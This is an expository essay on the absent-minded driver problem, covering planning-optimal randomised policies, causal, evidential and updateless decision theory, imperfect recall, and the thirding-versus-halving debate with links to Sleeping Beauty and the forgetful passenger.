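# The absent-minded driver: decisions that can return to the same state of mind, and the case against causal decision theory

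## The driver's problem and the ideas needed to state it

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A driver may have to make the same choice at two places that look alike, and at either one he cannot tell whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show that a plan can be the best one available before a trip and yet look like a mistake to the driver carrying it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened on the way. Philosophers have since used the case to test rival theories of rational choice, because the answer seems to depend on what an agent may assume about his own choices at other moments.

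### The story and its tree

A man sits in a bar planning his drive home. To get there, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the road. Piccione and Rubinstein assign payoffs of 0 to the first exit, 4 to home and 1 to the motel. The payoffs measure how much the man values each outcome, on a scale that lets him compare gambles by their average payoff.

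The driver knows that he is absent-minded. When he comes to an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, because he cannot remember how many he has passed. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find this hard to believe with two intersections could imagine the seventeenth instead. They also deny him any outside aid to memory. If he could make a pencil mark on the dashboard at the first intersection, the problem would disappear, because he would always know which intersection he was at.

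Game theorists draw a situation like this as a tree. Each fork is a point where someone must act, each branch is an act, and each path ends in a payoff. The driver's tree has two forks. At the first intersection, exiting gives a payoff of 0 and continuing leads to the second intersection. There, exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1. The tree has no other players and no chance moves, so anything the driver is unsure of on the road is due to his own memory and choices.

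Game theorists group the decision points that an agent cannot tell apart into information sets. An agent at any point in an information set cannot tell which of its points he is at. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard model in detail. In this model, the agent always knows the shape of the whole tree. The same acts must be open to him at every point in a set, because otherwise he could work out where he was from his options. The driver's two intersections form a single information set. Unusually, both lie on the same path, so a driver who reaches the second intersection passes through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein named this feature absentmindedness.

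### Planning in the bar

A pure strategy fixes one act for each information set. The driver has one information set and two acts, so he has two pure strategies: always exit, worth 0, and always continue, worth 1. He would most like to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, which is worth 4. A driver with an ordinary memory would do that, but the absent-minded driver cannot because he can't tell which intersection he is at.

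The absent-minded driver can average more than 1 by leaving something to chance, but not if he randomizes only once, before he sets out. Suppose he tosses a coin in the bar, resolving to continue at every intersection if it lands heads and to exit at every intersection if it lands tails. He gets 1 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would get by always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that no such lottery can beat the best pure strategy, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it.

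If he instead takes the coin along and tosses it at each intersection, he has a 1/2 probability of exiting at the first and getting 0. He has a 1/4 probability of continuing and then exiting, which brings him home for a payoff of 4, and a 1/4 probability of continuing twice and ending at the motel for a payoff of 1. His expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.25. He gains because the two tosses can differ, so he sometimes continues at the first intersection and exits at the second, which neither pure strategy allows.

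A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act at each information set, with a new draw at every visit. Game theorists usually call it a behavioural strategy, and the pure strategies are the special cases in which every probability is 0 or 1. For the driver a policy comes down to a single number p, the probability of continuing at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff, judged from the bar, is therefore

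(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The curve falls on either side of this point, so the only best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. A policy is *planning-optimal* if it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem starts (many papers write "ex ante optimal").

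| Policy | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit, p = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin, p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Best policy, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Always continue, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of a slightly higher p at each intersection explain why the best value is 2/3. At the first, continuing a little more often replaces a payoff of 0 with the expected payoff of a driver at the second intersection, which is 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. At the second, each extra time he continues he loses 3, the difference between home and motel, but he reaches that intersection only with probability p. Gain and loss balance when 4 − 3p = 3p, which again gives 2/3. The driver would like a high p at the first intersection and a low p at the second, but he has to use the same p at both. His randomizing device does not need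 to be precise, because any p between 1/3 and 1 beats always continuing.

### The same plan seen from the road

Piccione and Rubinstein first told the story without the coin, and the difficulty is easiest to see in that form. If the driver cannot randomise, he has only two pure strategies, and in the bar he rightly decides to continue, which gives him a payoff of 1.

He sets off and comes to an intersection, but he can't tell which one it is. He needs a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. He plans to continue at both intersections, so he will pass through each once, and he gives each location probability 1/2. (Writers on such beliefs disagree about the general rule, but the two main candidates, thirding and halving, both give 1/2 for a driver who is certain to continue.) If he exits now, he gets 0 if this is the first intersection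 and 4 if it is the second, for an average of 2. If he keeps to his plan, he gets 1. It seems that he ought to exit, and that doing so would double his expected payoff.

But he can reason this way at every intersection, including the first. A driver who does so exits at the first intersection and gets 0.

The driver may notice this and reason that, because he is the kind of driver who exits, he would have left the highway at any earlier intersection. This must therefore be the first one. But exiting at the first intersection is the worst thing he can do, so he should continue. If he settles on continuing, he is again a driver who passes both intersections, each location has probability 1/2, and exiting looks better. Piccione and Rubinstein rightly call this reasoning circular, because each choice supports a belief about his location that favors the other choice.

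In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) rejected the suggestion that the version without randomising is of little interest, and held that the paradox appears there in full strength. They argued that rational choice is choice from a given set of alternatives, and that rationality does not guarantee that the set includes a randomising device. That seems right, but the ban on coins does make a difference. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) noted that if the driver reconsiders only his present act, neither pure strategy is stable, whereas the policy of continuing with probability 2/3 is. The circle just described is thus partly an effect of the ban. Allowing a coin does not remove the conflict altogether, though. A driver who planned on p = 2/3 will again want to depart from his plan if he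 thinks he may already have passed the first intersection and takes himself to be choosing a new p for the rest of the trip.

### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the puzzle to a clash between two principles that each look harmless alone. The first is that an agent who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless he has learned something new or his preferences have changed. The second is that an agent should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs. In the bar version without a coin, the driver should continue under the first principle but exit under the second.

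For agents who forget nothing, the two principles never conflict, since the best plan made in advance remains the best at every point the agent reaches. Economists usually explain abandoned plans by a change in preferences or by new information. A man who set an early alarm may prefer to sleep when it rings because he now weighs the near future differently, and a traveller may change route after hearing that the road ahead is closed. When the driver reaches an intersection, the only change is that the time has come to carry out his plan. His preferences are the same as before, and he was already certain in the bar that he would come to an intersection.

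One way out that Piccione and Rubinstein consider is to restrict the second principle. The statistician Leonard Savage's classical theory of expected utility evaluates acts across possible *states* of the world, and it requires that the state not depend on the act. "I am at the second intersection" violates this requirement because the driver can only get there by continuing, so the state's probability depends on the disposition he is evaluating. Another way out is to divide the driver into several selves, each controlling one moment and taking the others' conduct as given. Piccione and Rubinstein did not settle on either. They thought it obvious that a driver who can commit himself in advance should commit to the planning-optimal policy, but they left open how he should reason at the intersection if he is free to reconsider.

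### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Tewolde and colleagues explain that to calculate anything at the intersection, the driver needs a probability for each place where he might be and a view about how his choice at this place bears on his choice at the other. The main theories of rational choice disagree about the second requirement.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would cause, holding fixed everything it would not cause. The driver's decision at one intersection can determine whether he reaches the next, but it does not affect what he would decide there. A driver who follows CDT therefore asks what would happen if he departed from his policy on this occasion and kept to it on any other.

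According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by how good an outcome he should expect on learning that he performs it. The driver is in the same state of mind at both intersections, so learning that he exits at one is evidence about what he does at the other. In the version of EDT that Tewolde and colleagues use, a driver who considers a new p at one intersection assumes that he adopts it at both.

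Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents EDT and CDT as ways of maximising expected utility that differ over whether the states in the calculation must be causally or only probabilistically independent of the acts. A standard example that separates them, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, has two isolated people who think exactly alike and must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If one cooperates, the other probably will too, but neither's choice causes the other's. EDT recommends cooperating when the two are enough alike, and CDT recommends against it. The driver is in a similar position with respect to himself at the other intersection, except that his choice at the first can prevent him from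 ever having to choose at the second.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) says an agent should follow the policy that is best according to the beliefs he had before making any observations. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts it with CDT and EDT, which both pick the best act given updated beliefs. Under UDT, the driver works out or remembers the planning-optimal policy and continues with probability 2/3. He can do this without assigning any probability to being at the first intersection. Dai himself considered this a shortcoming in an account of what the driver should believe.

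### Where the problem came from

The mathematics behind the driver's problem is older than the problem itself. In 1953 Harold Kuhn distinguished games in which players remember everything from games in which they do not, and game theorists mostly neglected the second kind afterwards. An exception was the mathematician John Isbell, who proved in 1957 that randomising afresh at each decision can be strictly better than every pure strategy only where there is absentmindedness. Isbell also gave such problems a less psychological reading, in which the decision maker may be an organisation whose many agents share its interests and act on different occasions, and it may have to give them all the same simple instructions. On this reading nobody has forgotten anything, and the driver is a firm that posts a man at each intersection and gives both the same instructions.

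Piccione and Rubinstein's paper appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* together with a set of replies. They wanted to show more generally that the usual model of a decision problem leaves open whether there is a planning stage, whether an agent may revise his strategy while carrying it out (and then revise it again), and whether he can randomise. The answers make no difference for an agent who remembers everything. Most of the attention, however, went to the driver. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, called the example "provocative and worth having" but denied that it contained any paradox. In their view, the driver has different things to consider at the planning stage and on the road, but a careful analysis shows no inconsistency between them. Several of the other replies also gave p = 2/3, though their authors disagreed about what the driver can plan and what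 he controls on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that a puzzle will naturally disappear once one makes specific assumptions, that these eminent critics had not all made the same ones, and that they themselves were still confused about how to resolve it.

The term "absentmindedness" is still used. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects problems with forgetful agents for comparing solution methods. Other theorists exclude the driver's problem by assumption. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) works with trees in which no course of events can cross the same information set twice, a condition it proposes to call the Heraclitus property.

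## Absentmindedness compared with other kinds of forgetting

Kuhn allowed players to forget things, but not in the way the driver does. According to Hillas and Kvasov's *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, his definition of a game required that no course of events pass through the same information set more than once. Isbell dropped this requirement and called games that meet it "linear" and the wider class "nonlinear". The names fit because the driver's payoff is a curve, whereas an ordinary forgetful agent's would be a straight line.

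### The agent's record

Piccione and Rubinstein define the kinds of memory using a record they call the agent's experience. At any decision point, the record lists in order the information sets the agent has passed through and the acts he chose there, and it ends with the set he is in now. An agent has *perfect recall* if his record is the same at any two decision points in the same information set. Otherwise the problem has *imperfect recall*, because the agent confuses two points that he could tell apart if he remembered everything he had known and done.

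An agent with perfect recall may still lack a lot of information. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that a player may be unable to tell two points in a game apart simply because he could not observe what chance or another player did. A card player who cannot see his opponent's hand has forgotten nothing, and his record of what he has seen and done is the same whichever hand it is.

*Absentmindedness*, in which one path passes through the same information set twice, is a special case of imperfect recall. Call the driver's only information set I. His record of information sets and actions is (I) at the first intersection and (I, continue, I) at the second. He has imperfect recall because these records differ within the same information set, and he is absent-minded because the first record is the beginning of the second.

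The absent-minded driver cannot tell apart two intersections that he can reach on the same trip, whereas other forgetful agents confuse points on different paths, at most one of which can occur. If the driver continues at each intersection with probability p = 2/3, he reaches the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3. These add up to more than 1, so he cannot use them directly as his probabilities for where he is.

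### Forgetting a chance event

An agent may want to revise his best plan partway through even if he never passes through the same information set twice, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call this example the "match-nature" game and give it the following payoffs. Chance goes left or right with equal probability. The agent sees which way it went, then either stops, for a payoff of 2, or continues. If he continues, he forgets what chance did and must choose between L and R. If chance went left, the payoff is 3 for L and −6 for R, and if it went right, the payoff is −2 for L and 4 for R.

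| If chance goes left | If chance goes right | Choice after continuing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | None | 2 |
| Stop | Continue | R | 3 |
| Continue | Stop | L | 2.5 |
| Continue | Continue | L | 0.5 |
| Continue | Continue | R | −1 |

The best plan is to stop if chance goes left, and to continue and choose R if it goes right. If chance does go left, the plan gives the agent 2, but he can see that continuing and then choosing L would give him 3. He is tempted to change his plan, and unlike the driver he can cite new information as a reason, since he did not know beforehand which way chance would go.

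But he will have forgotten this news when he needs it. If he gave in to the temptation after left and kept to his original plan after right, he would choose L in one case and R in the other, for an average of 3.5. The two points lie in the same information set, however, so no policy can assign L to one and R to the other. Halpern and Pass conclude that such a change of plan does not respect the structure of the game.

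Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, went further and doubted that the agent has any reason to revise his plan. After left, he cannot plan to choose L later, because by then he will not remember having changed his mind. Having noticed nothing that conflicts with his original plan, he will assume that he has followed it, infer that chance went right, and choose R. Continuing after left would therefore get him −6, so he does better to stop. Battigalli thought the point even more compelling if two partners with the same interests share the decisions. The first sees what chance did, and the second, who makes the final choice, would take the first one's continuing as a sign that chance went right.

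When Piccione and Rubinstein test whether an agent wants to revise his plan, they assume that he can commit to a new one for the rest of the problem. They acknowledged that a complete model should state how far he can use what he knows now to influence his later choice. Battigalli's objection seems right if the agent forgets a changed intention along with the chance event that prompted it. If he remembered the intention to choose L and forgot only the reason for it, he would in effect still remember the outcome of the chance event.

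The meaning of the information set also depends on whether the agent remembers his plan. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, observe that an agent who follows the best plan reaches the final choice only if chance has gone right. If he remembers the plan, he therefore knows where he is, and it is unclear in what sense he cannot tell the two points apart. If he has forgotten it, he may be able to work it out again, but only if there is a single best plan. Their later paper changes the payoffs after right to −6 for L and 3 for R, so that two plans tie at 2.5, one using L and the other R. An agent who cannot recall which plan he adopted might prudently stop in both cases and take 2.

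The driver gets no such help from knowing his plan. Unless he always exits, he may be at either intersection, whatever plan he follows.

Forgetting one's own acts causes fewer problems than forgetting chance events. According to Battigalli's summary of a result by Piccione and Rubinstein, if an agent is not absent-minded and remembers what he knew about chance, forgetting at most his own choices, then the best plans are exactly those he would never want to replace along the way. (He can still get stuck in a bad plan if he may change only one act at a time, as in their Example 3.) An agent may therefore want to abandon a best plan because he forgets what he knew about chance or because he is absent-minded.

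### Why randomising helps only the absent-minded

Isbell's result that only an absent-minded agent can gain by randomising separates the driver more sharply from the agent in the match-nature game. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof that without absentmindedness some pure strategy always does at least as well as any given policy, and the match-nature game shows how it works. Let s be the probability that the agent continues after left, t the probability that he continues after right, and r the probability that he then chooses R. His expected payoff is

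2 + s/2 − 2t − (9/2)sr + 3tr.

Some terms multiply two different probabilities, but no term contains the same probability twice, because a course of events passes through each information set at most once. With t and r fixed, the agent's payoff is a straight line in s, so it is highest at s = 0 or s = 1, and he can replace s by one of these values without lowering his payoff. Doing the same with t and then r gives him a pure strategy at least as good as his original policy. If an information set offers more than two acts, the payoff is (up to a constant) a weighted average of the acts' values, so he can put all the weight on the best act without lowering his payoff.

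Suppose he starts by tossing a fair coin at every choice, which gives him 0.875. With t and r at 1/2, the line slopes downwards in s, so he sets s to 0 and gets 1.75. The line for t also slopes downwards, so he sets t to 0 as well. He now always stops and gets 2, and the value of r no longer matters. He has missed the best plan, which gives 3. The proof guarantees that a pure strategy can match any policy, so at least one pure strategy is among the best policies, but improving one choice at a time may not lead to it.

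The proof fails at its first step for the driver. Both factors in his probability of getting home, p(1 − p), come from choices at the same information set. His payoff, 4p − 3p², therefore contains a squared term, and it peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1. He also cannot hold his probability of continuing fixed at one intersection while he adjusts it at the other, because a policy has only one p for both.

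Absentmindedness does not always make randomising worthwhile. If the motel were worth 2 or more instead of 1, the driver's best policy would be always to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore prove the converse only for suitably chosen payoffs. Any tree with absentmindedness has a path that requires two different acts at the same information set. If the end of this path pays 1 and every other outcome pays 0, no pure strategy can reach the 1, but any policy that gives every act some probability will sometimes do so. For example, if only home were worth anything to the driver, always exiting and always continuing would both earn him nothing, while tossing a fair coin at each intersection would get him home a quarter of the time.

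The driver's draws at the two intersections must be independent. A device that repeated its first result at the second intersection would be no better than a coin tossed in the bar, which can never take him home. He gains nothing by combining a coin toss in the bar with independent draws at the intersections. If the coin chose between two values of p, for instance, his payoff would be an average of two values of 4p − 3p², neither of which can exceed 4/3.

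With other kinds of forgetting, choosing a whole plan at random at the outset can achieve what choosing at random separately at each step cannot. An agent who forgets his first act cannot match his second act to it by making a new random choice, but he can if he chose a whole plan in advance and remembers it. Hillas and Kvasov describe a two-player game in which one player needs to do this. He should play "in" followed by S a quarter of the time and "out" followed by D the rest of the time, which he cannot do by randomizing separately at each step. He needs to randomize so that his opponent cannot predict what he will do. If he were acting alone and were not absentminded, he would have no use for either kind of randomizing.

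### Forgetting without a lapse of memory

Imperfect recall can describe a team whose members have different information, as well as a person with a poor memory. Battigalli traces the team interpretation to von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding book on game theory, which treated two bridge partners as a single forgetful player. Each partner sees only his own cards, so the "player" knows one hand when making one bid and has forgotten it by the next. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) uses a simpler example. Someone rolls a die, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and whether the roll is odd or even determines whether they win by matching. If Alice sees the die and Bob does not, the team has forgotten the roll by the time Bob chooses. Reinhard Selten, whose work in 1975 did much to make perfect recall a standard assumption, took individuals to have unlimited memory. He held that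 a game must have perfect recall if its players are individuals rather than teams.

These teams forget but are not absent-minded, because each member has his own place in the game and can have his own instructions. The same is true of an organisation whose agents merely cannot communicate, which Piccione and Rubinstein mention as another source of imperfect recall. But Isbell's organisation is absent-minded, even if its files are complete, because it sends the same instruction to agents who act one after another.

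A single person can be in this position with his memory intact. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver at the seventeenth exit may perfectly remember every intersection he has passed and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. His inability to draw that inference brings the problem close to the study of bounded rationality, the theory of agents with limited powers of reasoning. Agents may also choose to forget. In their 2014 paper, Halpern and Pass model players as computing machines whose utility is lower when their computation is more complex, and a player may reasonably prefer a machine with too few internal states to record the whole history.

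Some theorists would rather remove absentmindedness from the model. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one can and should set up decision problems so that no information set contains two points on the same path. For the driver, one might imagine two agents and let a fair coin decide which of them stands at the first intersection. Neither knows which intersection he is at, but each has his own information set. If they continue with probabilities a and b, their expected payoff is 2a + 2b − 3ab, which has no squared terms. As Isbell's result requires, a pure strategy is best: one agent always continues and the other always exits, for an average payoff of 2. Splitting the driver in two removes the repeated visit, but one recovers his original problem, with payoff 4p − 3p², only by requiring both agents to continue with the same probability p.

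### Information that does not form clean groups

In all these cases, if the driver cannot rule out the second intersection when he is at the first, he also cannot rule out the first when he is at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein note that real forgetting can be one-sided. A driver might always recognise the first intersection when he is there, yet be unsure at the second which one he has reached. At the first he considers only the first possible, and at the second he considers both possible, so the two sets of possibilities overlap. A careful reasoner at the second intersection could work out where he is, because he would have been sure at the first. A model of this kind of forgetting therefore has to describe an agent who does not make that inference.

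Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, studied variants of the problem in which the information sets do not divide up the decision points. He used them to construct a counterexample to a result of Piccione and Rubinstein's, that a planning-optimal policy is always a *CDT equilibrium*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it finds no single act better than those it prescribes. (Board uses the older term "action-optimal".)

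The lopsided driver shows how the result can fail. His best plan is to continue when he is sure he is at the first intersection and to exit when he is unsure, which takes him home for a payoff of 4. But when he reaches the second intersection, he is unsure. Suppose he gives each intersection a probability of 1/2, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting then seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4. Continuing seems to be worth 2.5, because he expects 4 if this is the first intersection, since he would exit at the second, and 1 if this is the second. He therefore continues and ends up at the motel. He is content with his policy only if he expects to continue with probability 1/3 when unsure. Both acts then seem to be worth 2, and the policy actually gives him 3, compared with 4 from the best plan.

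Board also showed that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. Extra information normally cannot hurt a single agent with perfect recall, because he could always act as if he did not have it. This does not hold for an agent who draws the wrong conclusions from what he knows. Neither of Board's results counts against the original driver's best policy, since his two intersections form a single information set and he does not make this mistake.

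## How likely is it that this is the first intersection?

The driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability p. These add up to more than 1, so he needs a rule to convert them into probabilities for where he is now. Writers on the problem have defended two rules, which agree when he is certain to exit or certain to continue but disagree for every policy in between.

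### Counting visits and counting trips

Suppose the driver makes the trip 900 times, continuing at each intersection with probability p = 2/3. He reaches the first intersection 900 times and the second 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 visits are to the first. If he takes that share, 3/5, as his probability of being at the first intersection now, he is *thirding*. In general, thirding gives the first intersection probability 1/(1+p) and the second p/(1+p). If he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, thirding gives the first a probability of 2/3.

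Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs "consistent". They define the probability of a decision point as its long-run share of all visits to the information set when an agent faces the problem repeatedly. Without absentmindedness, this is Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of reaching the point by the probability of reaching the set. For the driver, the divisor is 1 + p, which is not a probability, and Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the likeness to Bayes' rule is "only notational".

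The other rule, *halving*, first assigns probabilities to whole trips. In the bar, the driver gave probability 1/3 to a trip that ends at the first exit and 2/3 to one that goes on to the second intersection. He has since seen only what he expected to see on either kind of trip, so he keeps these probabilities. The longer trip includes two intersections, and he splits its 2/3 equally between them. The probability that he is at the first intersection is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, or in general (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. With a fair coin it is 3/4. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs "Z-consistent", after their letter for the set of endpoints of the tree. They used the first definition in their paper but found halving reasonable too, and had no firm view about which was right.

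| Policy | First intersection, thirding | First intersection, halving |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| p = 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| p = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Tewolde and colleagues extend both rules to any problem with a single forgetful agent. Their version of thirding uses the expected number of visits to an information set, and their version of halving uses the probability of visiting it at least once. For the driver, the expected number is 1 + p and the probability is 1. A course of events that passes through the set more often therefore gets more weight under thirding, but not under halving, which considers only whether it passes through at least once.

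Thirding and halving also give different probabilities that the driver is on a trip that ends at the first exit. Only 300 of his 1,500 visits belong to such trips, so thirding gives 1/5, down from 1/3 in the bar. Halving still gives 1/3.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know this disagreement best from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. In Adam Elga's 2000 version, quoted in *Bayesian Beauty*, the question is how strongly she should believe, when she first wakes, that the coin landed heads. "Thirders", including Elga, answer 1/3, while "halfers", such as David Lewis, answer 1/2.

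Piccione and Rubinstein's first paper already contains a tree with this structure, Example 5. Chance sends the agent down one of two branches. He visits his information set once on the first branch and, if he continues, twice on the second. Consistent beliefs assign probability 1/3 to each of the three visits. Z-consistent beliefs assign 1/2 to the single visit and 1/4 to each of the others.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, compares the driver to Sleeping Beauty. A driver who tosses a fair coin is in her position if he exits on heads and continues on tails. He tosses it after he arrives at the first intersection, whereas the researchers usually toss Beauty's coin before she wakes on Monday. Schwarz agrees with the common view that this timing makes no difference, since the researchers do not need the result until Tuesday and could toss the coin on Monday night.

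Halfers argue that Beauty has learned nothing about the coin, so her confidence in heads should match its known chance of 1/2. Thirders can point out that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. But halfers need not accept that her belief should follow the frequency per waking rather than the frequency per experiment.

A better test is what she should think when told that it is Monday. This rules out Tuesday, which both camps (in their usual forms) consider as likely as a Monday with tails. A halfer had 1/2 for heads, 1/4 for Monday with tails and 1/4 for Tuesday, so her probability for heads rises to 2/3. If the toss is still to come, she is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads. A driver who halves has the same problem. If p = 2/3 and he sees a sign saying that this is the first intersection, he has to believe that he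 will continue with probability 1/2, although he knows that his device makes him continue with probability 2/3. In general, a halfer who reads the sign gives continuing a probability of p/(2 − p), while a thirder gives it exactly p.

 

Halfers who want to avoid that result can keep the probability of heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns what day it is. But this position, called double halving, requires her to abandon the ordinary rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

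### A probability that depends on the choice

Sleeping Beauty only has to form a belief. Milano and Perea (2024) note in *Rational updating at the crossroads* that she faces no decision that could affect how probable it is that she is awake at a given time. The driver's decision could affect how probable it is that he is at a given intersection, so the standard theory of choice doesn't cover his problem.

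Both 1/(1+p) and 1 − p/2 depend on p, which the driver is choosing, so Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts fails under either rule. A traveller deciding whether to carry an umbrella, by contrast, can start from a 30 per cent chance of rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. The driver might hold his location probability at the value his original plan gives it, or let it vary with each p he considers, and which he does affects what he will want to do on the road.

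Milano and Perea restore Savage's condition by changing what the driver is unsure of. In their first model, he does not know at which exits he will be absent-minded: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. At an exit where he is absent-minded, he drives straight on regardless of his plan and forgets the exit. Suppose these four states have probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If he plans to leave, he gets home when he misses only the first exit and ends at the motel when he misses both. This plan is worth 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5, while planning to continue is worth 1. When he notices an exit, he learns that he is not absent-minded at both, so leaving is now worth 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, and is still better than continuing. In this model, the plan and the choice agree for any probabilities.

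But the driver in this model has a different problem from the original driver, who notices every intersection, makes his own decision there and only later forgets it. Milano and Perea themselves describe the model as a reformulation, and they offer a second one that keeps to the original story.

### The forgetful passenger

Under thirding, the driver's beliefs about his trip change between the bar and the road, although he learns nothing unexpected. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, isolate this change by removing the decision about the route. A passenger sits in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. He does not control the car, cannot tell the intersections apart and does not remember whether he has passed one.

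At the start, his probability that the car will pass both intersections and reach the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, he gives 2/3 to being at the first, from which the car reaches the end with probability 1/4, and 1/3 to being at the second, from which it does so with probability 1/2. His probability of reaching the end is now

2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The driver was certain at the start that he would come to an intersection, so he learns nothing new when he arrives at one. Schwarz points out that a change of this kind violates the principle of Reflection, which says roughly that someone who knows what she will rationally believe later should believe it now.

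Aumann and colleagues show how the change would affect behaviour. At the start and at each intersection, someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. He refuses it at the start, where it is worth $25, but buys it at an intersection, where it is worth $33.33. If he knows that he will come to the first intersection and buy the ticket there, why doesn't he buy it at the start?

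Being at the start is like being at the first intersection and knowing it. A ticket bought at the first intersection has an expected loss of $5, while one bought at the second is worth $50 and has an expected gain of $20. The passenger would like to buy only at the second, but he can't tell the intersections apart, so he has to buy at both or at neither. If he buys at both, he gets the first ticket on every trip and the second on half of them, for an average gain of −5 + 20/2 = $5 per trip.

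Going through the possible trips confirms this. Half the time the car leaves at the first exit, and he loses $30 on one ticket. A quarter of the time it leaves at the second, and he loses $60 on two. In the remaining quarter he holds two winning tickets and gains $140. The average gain is again $5. He can work this out before he sets out, so refusing at the start and buying on the road are parts of one sensible plan.

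Aumann and colleagues also take the example to support thirding. Buying at every intersection breaks even at a price of $33.33. They infer from this that the first intersection must have probability 2/3, but the break-even price alone doesn't establish that.

A halfer who adds up the three kinds of trip gets the same $5 and the same break-even price, because the passenger holds two tickets on every trip that goes past the first exit. We can infer which belief is right from this price only if we assume some view of how buying at one intersection is related to buying at the other.

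A foreseeable change in belief doesn't require absentmindedness either. Aumann and colleagues describe a second passenger who never passes through the same information set twice, and whose probability of reaching his destination is certain to go from 1/3 at the start to 1/2 later. In a simple case of this kind, a car takes one of three roads with equal probability. The first has a red sign, the second has a blue sign, and the third has both, far enough apart for the passenger to forget one before he sees the other. Whichever sign he sees, two roads remain possible, and the probability of the third road rises to 1/2. No road has the same sign twice, so thirding and halving agree here. If a halfer objects to thirding because it allows foreseeable changes in belief, the same objection applies to halving.

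### What the best plan is worth on the road

Grove and Halpern (1997) describe a related puzzle about the driver himself in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. In the bar, the policy p = 2/3 is worth 4/3. On the road, a thirder gives probability 3/5 to the first intersection, where the policy is still worth 4/3, and 2/5 to the second, where it is worth 4 − 3p = 2, so its expected value is 8/5. He has not changed his policy, and he always knew he would come to an intersection, yet the trip now seems to be worth more. In the bar he would have considered 4/3 a fair price for the trip, but now he would refuse it.

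To analyse the puzzle, Grove and Halpern pair each possible trip with each intersection on it. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two ways to assign probabilities to these pairs, which correspond to thirding and halving. Under the best policy, the two methods give the following probabilities.

| Trip ends at | Driver is now at | Payoff | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | First intersection | 0 | 3/15 | 3/9 |
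| Home | First intersection | 4 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Home | Second intersection | 4 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Motel | First intersection | 1 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel | Second intersection | 1 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Expected payoff | | | 8/5 | 4/3 |

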